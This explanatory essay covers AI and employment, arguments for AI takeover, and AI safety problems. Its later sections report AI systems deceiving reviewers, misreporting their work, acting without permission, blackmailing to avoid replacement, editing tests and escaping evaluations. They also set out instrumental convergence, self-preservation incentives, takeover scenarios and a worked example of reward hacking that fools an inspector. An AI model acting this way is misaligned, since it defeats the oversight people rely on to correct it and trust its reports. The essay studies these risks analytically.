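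Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help with their own work. A possible reason for the fall is that language models are good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

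This pattern is good evidence that AI plays some part, because a general slump in hiring would not obviously produce it. But Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI diagnosis flawed. One alternative explanation is that American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and made firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates in the August paper, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed group, compared with the least exposed, stayed close to 18 percentage points. That test is limited because the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods.

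Education is a more serious difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the decline halved to 9 points. This adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI is best at replacing what people learn at university. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

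The size of the decline also depends on the starting date, because occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic. About 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom.

ADP's clients also differ from American employers as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. The finding is therefore much better supported for office industries than for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

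Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates, either compared with previous years or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers because unemployment in this group is always higher just after graduation. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet started looking.

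Both results can be right, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The household survey also includes few people in any narrow group, so a moderate effect could go unnoticed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues against AI as the cause because unemployment had risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. A weak job market for all young people would explain that pattern better than AI would, but it would not explain the difference between occupations in the payroll data.

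California's unemployment benefit claims cover people who lose jobs but not those who never found one. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, and sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, the centre of the technology industry. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of these layoffs might have happened without AI. In September, the three-month average of claims from exposed occupations fell by 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the measure of exposure.

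### The whole economy

If AI were already causing lasting mass unemployment, national statistics would show it, and in December 2026 they do not. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and thought employers were running out of people to hire, while others were alarmed. A job count cannot show whether AI is taking jobs, since hiring could slow because employers need fewer workers or because too few workers are available.

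The shortfall is easier to see in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and a group called RAISE US. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Its researchers think the missing workers were never hired, which fits the payroll data. They also mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, however, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

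Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from YouGov in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 per cent had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent had won a promotion or other advancement that they connected with AI. Three per cent of American workers would be about five million people, but the figure is based on only about 40 respondents, who may be wrong about why they lost their jobs. The survey also could not count jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

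AI might also reduce pay before it reduces employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that after 2023, real wages grew more slowly in occupations where people used AI heavily, especially among the lowest paid, with no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study found nearly the reverse, with a large difference in young people's employment and little in base pay. The two studies measured exposure to AI differently, and the Apollo paper did not focus on the young. The effect on wages is still unclear.

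In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, they found almost no effect on pay or hours, even in occupations where most people had used it. That was before AI systems could work for hours on their own, so the study is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs in 2026.

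Output per worker has risen in the industries that use AI most. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, cites financial researcher Eric Basmajian's calculation that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance has risen from 2.2 to 5.0 per cent a year since 2022. Productivity rises both when a firm cuts staff while keeping sales steady and when it sells more with the same staff, so the figure alone cannot show which of the two AI is causing.

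Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI, because they expect to need fewer people. This possibility is a further problem for every study that relies on dates. If firms do this, young workers could already be missing out on jobs because of AI that employers have not started using, and those jobs could come back if the AI disappoints.

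### Call centres and software

Call centres are a good test because chatbots clearly can answer routine questions. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, forecast that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

The occupation has begun to shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, which is still a long way from "totally gone". Employment has fallen year on year in only eight quarters since 2009, and those were the latest eight. The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots but doesn't prove they are responsible, since customers have also moved to websites and apps.

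In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry was still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts its workforce at about 1.9 million in 2025. That figure includes information technology and other office services as well as call centres, so growth elsewhere in the industry could hide a decline in telephone work. AI may also help Filipino workers compete. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language barriers fall. The magazine cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. Growth in the Philippines can therefore come at the expense of agents in richer countries, so it does not show that AI has left the occupation unharmed.

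The size of the decline will depend on demand. *where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls is fixed, because nobody rings the bank more often when the bank's costs fall. In the office example, that means an elasticity of zero, and 60 of the 100 workers would remain. This is probably close to true for complaints and lost passwords, but less true for sales calls, or for advice that companies now ration by keeping people on hold. The post also explains that replacement has been slow because the technology was not good enough, so some companies that dismissed their agents soon rehired them.

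In software, AI has increased the amount of work people can do far more than the amount they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the activity and AI use of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up a new AI tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code under supervision brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

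But the developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong, and these steps slow down the rest. A firm that judged by the quantity of code might conclude that 36 developers could now do the work of 100, but it would need about 77 to publish the same number of releases.

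Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen moderately but total use had not. This may mean that demand for apps is inelastic, since people have limited time to spend on their phones, but much software never reaches an app store. The study did not measure employment. Developers who take up a new tool may also differ from the developers they were matched with, for instance because they are about to start a big project. The bottlenecks the study found existed in early 2026, and better AI may remove them.

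### Whether this time is different

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Other company leaders have different views. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calling the idea that AI reduces jobs "complete nonsense". They also report that Altman had expected more displacement by 2026 than has happened. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession, but Fairlie and Wu's figures for that summer do not support that worry. American unemployment is still far below the range Amodei warned of, but his five years run until 2030, so his forecast can't be judged yet.

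The argument behind Amodei's warning does not depend on his date. In the past, workers whose tasks went to machines moved to tasks that machines could not do, and new industries kept creating more such tasks. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts. Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI differs because it covers so many human mental abilities and improves so quickly. People who retrain for another kind of office work may find that AI has learned it too. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. If AI can take over each new task as soon as it appears, there is no reinstatement effect to offset displacement.

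Economists often reply that people have wrongly predicted the end of work before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment and real wages kept rising through earlier waves of technology, and attribute this to the generality of human ability. That account of the past is fair, and the historical record is strong evidence about narrow machines. But it is much weaker evidence about AGI, whose developers hope to reproduce that generality, so it cannot settle the argument.

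A better reply is that human work can be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in software, so more of one makes the other more valuable. If a product needs even one step that only people can do, cheap AI can raise demand for the people who do it. AI can therefore be very capable while total employment hardly changes. But demand for workers could hold up until AI takes over the last human step and then fall quickly, so today's employment figures are a poor guide to what would happen after that.

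Comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain why countries trade, also implies that people would still have work even if AI were better than them at everything. Computers would be in limited supply, so it would be most profitable to use them where their lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the work would pay a decent wage. If a computer can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, no employer who cares only about cost will pay that person more than 50 cents. Wages would then depend on how scarce computers remained and how much extra customers would pay for a human nurse, teacher or musician.

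Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to prevent that outcome by creating jobs. In the essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposes spending some of the gains from AI on caregiving, education and public services, where there is plenty of work that nobody pays for. He prefers this to cash payments because workers can demand better wages and conditions when employers compete for them. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had asked for an income without work. Sperling's plan would suit an economy in which AI had shrunk many occupations but people could still do other useful work. If AI could do that work too, governments would be paying for jobs mainly because people wanted them, and the committee's proposal would be harder to avoid.

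## The takeover in films and the takeover in research

In films, a machine takeover usually starts when a machine becomes self-aware. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the war of the earlier film is traced to a military network called Skynet. When it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Metal soldiers then hunt down the survivors. Dr Gall had a similar theory in *R.U.R.*, where he blamed himself for making some of the Robots more human. AI safety researchers mostly have a less dramatic worry, that software will work very effectively towards a goal nobody intended.

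*2001: A Space Odyssey* is closer than most films to the takeover that AI safety researchers describe. HAL has no body apart from the ship it runs, and it doesn't hate the astronauts. It turns on them when they plan to disconnect it, because it thinks this would endanger the mission. The plot would still work without HAL's soft voice and its apparent fear of dying.

### Malice, consciousness and bodies

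Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to correct the popular picture in 2014. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum, he wrote that advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or be malicious, and that such stories make AI systems too much like people. He worried that a system might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all available resources for its goals. He quoted his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that an AI neither loves nor hates people but can use their atoms for something else.

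People treat animals this way all the time. A crew that builds a road through a colony of field mice has nothing against mice.

Consciousness doesn't matter to the argument either. A chess program beats people because it picks moves that lead to checkmate, whether or not it feels anything. In this sense, a system's "goal" is the result its actions keep working towards even when something gets in the way. Nobody knows whether an AI system could be conscious, but one with bad aims could be dangerous without being conscious, and a conscious one could be safe if its aims were kind.

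A body would be useful to such a system but isn't necessary. Software can send email, move money, write more software, and pay or persuade people to do physical work. Without a body, the system would at first need people to keep the power stations running, and if it killed everyone too early it would soon stop working. Samuel Butler expected the machines to keep people comfortable for roughly this reason.

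Some researchers share the popular expectation of a sudden revolt, which Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, uses the term for a system that seems aligned in training but shows other priorities after release, once it is capable enough. Its users would see this as a betrayal, though its goals might never have changed. Other researchers expect people to hand over power gradually, without a revolt.

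### The argument in steps

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The argument that this could happen has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the systems will have reason to seek both.
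4. People may be unable to correct the systems in time.
5. Therefore humanity may lose control of AI systems, which may perhaps destroy it.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the argument's third premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom combined it with the second in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a system with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so a more intelligent system will not automatically be kinder. Stuart Russell, as Muehlhauser quotes him, emphasises that human values are very hard to define, and that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources to do its job.

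Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, hold the most extreme version of this view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote separately from the book, draws nearly the same conclusion and calls extinction "the expected outcome". It also says that governments could prevent extinction with sufficiently aggressive policies.

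The difference between "may" and "will" matters a great deal when an argument has four premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four hold at 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the chance is about 6 per cent. Two people who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates.

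### Systems more capable than people

Bensinger and colleagues argue that nothing stops AI at the human level. They point to the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, which is harder to arrange for running a company or a war.

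In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimate when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They give the second milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

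Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8, if the effects compound).

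They then extended the trend. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The group's own computer model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 figure, gave an earlier median of February 2027 because it includes the assumption that automated research speeds up further research. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This is the process I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Researchers have measured only its start, so his assumption that it would keep going is still untested.

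The measurement is also less certain than it looks when given as a number. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust the assessors' judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the assessors were themselves unsure.

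The forecasters' dates have moved a lot. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group known, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's measurable forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even their most aggressive forecast at that point gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large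 as the one METR's estimate implied three months later.

Forecasters are right to change their minds when evidence surprises them, but the exact years they predict aren't reliable. The first premise doesn't depend on an exact year. Muehlhauser accepted it in 2014, even though he expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, because he thought making it safe would take decades. The new forecasts, if they are right, change only how much time is left for that work.

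### Goals that nobody intended

Developers build a modern AI system by starting with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and letting an automatic process change them repeatedly so that the system's output scores better. They do not write the system's goals into it. Soares therefore describes AI as "grown" rather than "crafted", a contrast he discusses with Greenberg in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who like sex and sweet food, and who invented contraception.

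In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, lays out the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that training with present methods will produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless by human standards. A superintelligence could take over and create that world. Carlsmith doubts that AI must share human values so exactly to be safe. The analogy with evolution shows that a training process can produce drives nobody would have predicted. It doesn't show how far those drives will be from the intended ones, because developers can inspect and retrain a system, which evolution could not do.

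Paul Christiano gave a simpler version in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which he delivered at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) dates the lectures to 9–11 November. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and had recently joined the board of the company's foundation, but he was giving his own views.

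According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano and Hinton argued that training rewards a system for getting a high score, not for really helping. Suppose one model tries to solve the user's problem and another tries to produce whatever the grader will approve. The two behave alike and get the same marks except when the grader is mistaken, and then the second model gets the higher mark. Training therefore cannot reliably favour the first model. The problem gets worse as systems take on work that is harder for people to check.

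Ajeya Cotra had earlier described where this might lead in a thought experiment, which she recounts in the podcast *Introduction and AI Risks Overview*. A company trains a model called Alex, which comes to understand the world well, including how its own training works. Training leaves Alex with some aim other than being helpful, perhaps getting as much reward as possible. Alex then has a reason to help while people control the rewards, but also to seize control if it can.

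In tests, AI systems have behaved in ways that fit the second premise. Christiano cited an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When human reviewers got in the way of its task, Claude concealed what it had done and invented a supporter to put pressure on them. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, and it apparently did so to finish the task. Reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the work properly, is a milder form of the same problem.

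OpenAI's decision about its model GPT-6.1 Astra is more telling, because the company gave up a product. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how OpenAI dropped a release planned for October over concerns that its own researchers had raised. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, quotes an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision.

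GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in both respects, although it was more capable. This is good evidence that alignment does not improve automatically as systems become more capable. But overstepping instructions and misreporting the results fall far short of a plan to take power. The case also supports testing, because OpenAI found the problem and acted on it before release.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

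Omohundro argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A system that plays chess, cures diseases or makes paper clips will do better with more computers and more money, and will do nothing if somebody switches it off. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. A system also has reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. Bostrom named this *instrumental convergence* because such steps are instruments for reaching the final goal, and many final goals converge on them.

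A simple calculation shows why the claim covers "almost any" goal. Suppose a system can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to be the one that best meets the system's goal, then staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a more general result of this kind for idealised systems that always choose the best action.

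In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) applies the reasoning to training by reward. A system that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to gain complete control over that reward if it can do so confidently, which means blocking human control.

Cohen's proviso about confidence matters because it makes the good conduct of today's systems only limited evidence of how more capable ones will behave. Suppose a system can get 60 per cent of what it wants by staying obedient, everything it wants by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent, so a weak system would behave well and a stronger one with the same goal would not.

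The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to real systems that resemble the idealised ones. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can try to train a system to accept being switched off. Russell proposes building systems that are unsure what people want, so that they treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they are doing something wrong. A system might also have no long-range goal, only habits for handling the task in front of it.

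Experiments give the premise some support. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in invented office scenarios, and some models used blackmail when they learned that the fictional company planned to replace them. This shows that self-protective behaviour can appear without anyone training for it. However, the researchers had deliberately given the models few other ways to reach their goals, and a model trained on human writing may have been following a familiar story. The experiments don't show that models seek power in ordinary use.

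### Correcting them in time

People can correct today's systems. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The fourth premise is therefore about systems that don't exist yet, and the evidence for it mostly concerns why present methods could stop working.

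One reason is that tests become less informative. Christiano told his audience that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A developer who sees good behaviour during a test therefore can't tell whether it will continue afterwards. Hinton compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

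Speed makes this worse. Christiano thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that the "brakes" may already be inadequate. He wants developers to slow down immediately, by not training bigger and smarter models, until they have the means to slow down later. He fears that developers will wait until the danger is obvious and then be unable to stop, because each expects somebody else to continue.

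Theft could also make it hard to stop development. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a foreign rival stole a nearly finished superintelligence, the American government might have to choose between continuing with something it thought unsafe and letting the rival go ahead alone. Christiano estimated that fixing the security would take at least some months and possibly a year.

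Michael Cohen's proposed technical remedies include making systems pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, training them to imitate people, and giving them goals that cover only the near future. All of these seem to make a system less capable, so a company that adopts them could fall behind one that doesn't. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will help to solve the problem while they are still controllable. This premise is the least tested, because it depends on how companies and governments behave in a crisis as well as on technology. Muehlhauser allowed that companies and governments might cooperate as they did to protect the ozone layer.

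### From losing control to extinction

Christiano began his first lecture by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In his definition, as given in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible.

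That definition doesn't require anyone to die. Christiano treated deaths as a separate question, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards, if they could no longer keep their environment habitable. He said the takeover would end human self-determination even if everybody survived.

People often confuse loss of control, disempowerment and extinction. Loss of control can be limited and temporary, as when a company cannot remove a rogue program from its network for a week. Disempowerment affects all of society and may be permanent. For extinction to follow, there must also be a reason why the systems in control would kill people or let them die.

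Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to see why an AI that took over would kill people. Factories and power plants that expanded without limit would eventually overheat the planet or strip it of resources, and the system would have reason to remove people who might build a rival superintelligence. But a system that controlled the world's resources could keep eight billion people alive with a tiny share of them. If its drives included even a little concern for people, it might well do so. It might also keep some people for study or trade. These possibilities make extinction less certain than takeover, though people would not regain power in any of them.

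### Takeover by people using AI

A few people could also seize power with AI systems that do exactly what they are told. Today, a president or company head who wants to stage a coup needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. Obedient AI systems could replace these people and would not refuse. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and disempowerment by AI.

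This would be misuse. Successful alignment would not prevent it, and would even make a would-be dictator's systems more reliable. Protection requires other measures, such as laws that limit who may command the most powerful systems, or systems that refuse to help with a coup. The second remedy conflicts with efforts to make AI obedient, since a system that can refuse a dictator might also refuse someone trying to correct it. The Americans who told Quinnipiac that they worried more about humans using AI than about autonomous agents were worried about a serious danger, though a different one from that in *The Terminator*.

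In practice the two kinds of takeover could be hard to tell apart. Christiano warned that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down by force, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the emergency or the government was using AI as an excuse to seize power.

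## Accidents now and catastrophe later: how researchers divide the risks

Most AI safety research is about failures much smaller than a takeover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave this research an early agenda. It focuses on *accidents*, in which a designer has some task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected instead. The harm can be as small as a broken vase, as long as neither the designers nor the users intended it.

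Public discussion of accidents had until then concentrated on superintelligence. Dario Amodei and five co-authors argued that researchers "need not invoke these extreme scenarios", which can lead to vague speculation, because they could already run experiments on the failures of ordinary systems. They expected the same problems to matter more as AI became more capable, but they were giving advice about how to do research and took no position on whether a catastrophe was likely. Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano have since become well known for their warnings.

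### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

The first is *side effects*. If the robot earns points only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase in its way, because breaking the vase loses no points. Its designers could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage. They could instead subtract points for any change to the room, but the robot would then try to stop other people from moving things. A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but even standing still can do damage when the robot is carrying something heavy.

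*Reward hacking* would be hiding a mess so that it no longer counts, which earns the robot its score without the work.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly takes too much time or effort to do often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a dropped phone. Its owners can't label every object on the floor, so it has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to collect, such as whether people seem happy when they see the office. The robot can more easily satisfy these signals without doing the job.

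*Safe exploration* concerns systems that learn by trial and error. A cleaning robot can safely experiment with different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

*Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system learned in and the conditions it works in. A robot's habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory, and the robot may give no sign that it can't handle the new conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment on a closely related failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

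All five problems can occur in systems far less intelligent than people. They become more serious when a system acts without waiting for approval. A speech recogniser can do little damage because it only gives people text, whereas a program that runs industrial machinery can do harm before anyone has time to correct it.

### How reward hacking works

Suppose the robot earns 10 points whenever its camera shows no mess. It loses 6 points for the time and energy needed to clean up a mess, 1 point for covering the mess with a rug, and none for switching off its camera.

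| Action | Points earned | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up the mess | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Cover the mess | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Switch off the camera | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training that rewards a higher score will push the robot from cleaning up messes towards covering them up, and then towards switching off the camera if it ever tries that. The mistake is in the scoring rule, which rewards the appearance of a clean office. The robot needs no ill will and makes no error in calculation.

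Its owner might set up the camera so that the robot can't switch it off, and then check under the rugs. If an inspector finds each hidden mess with probability *p* and cancels the 10 points, covering a mess earns 10(1 − *p*) − 1, or 9 − 10*p*, points on average. Cleaning earns 4 points, so it is better than covering only if the inspector finds more than half of the hidden messes. An additional penalty of 15 points lowers the average for covering to 9 − 25*p*, so cleaning is better if the inspector finds more than one in five.

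But this works only if the robot cannot fool the inspector. If it loses 2 points by hiding the mess where nobody will ever look, it nets 8, which is more than it would get by cleaning, however often the inspector comes. A more capable robot is likely to find more tricks like this. Changing how the robot earns points may only lead it to a different trick. If it gets 10 points for each mess it cleans up and loses 1 by making a mess, it can net 3 points every time it dirties the floor and cleans it again.

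Amodei and colleagues connected reward hacking to Goodhart's law in economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. They rejected the objection that reward hacking only shows the incompetence of individual designers, because it had turned up in too many fields. In one case, an evolutionary program meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They admitted that developers could usually correct such faults in the simple systems of 2016. They were more worried about systems whose reward depends on a person's judgement, because these systems could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

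In language models, most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model may find the answer to a test question on a public website or in an earlier version of the code it is working on. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes the typical case of early 2026 as a single agent that edits the tests its program has to pass or opens an answer file it should not see. More capable models go further. When OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software, it obtained the original and submitted a copy. Its written reasoning mentioned the question of whether this was allowed but did not pursue it.

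A system can also hack human approval. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. This is a small-scale version of the problem Christiano described in his lectures. Penalizing cheating reduces it, but can also teach a model to cheat in ways its monitors miss.

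By August 2026 METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied the people using them, escaped from a test or reported false results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That many cases can't be a one-off, but they don't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed honestly over the same period.

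### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 many researchers divided the risks from AI into accidents and misuse, such as faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division focuses on the last step before the harm, when a system malfunctions or a malicious person uses it. They proposed a third category, *structural risk*, for harm that comes from the way AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, with no single failure or culprit.

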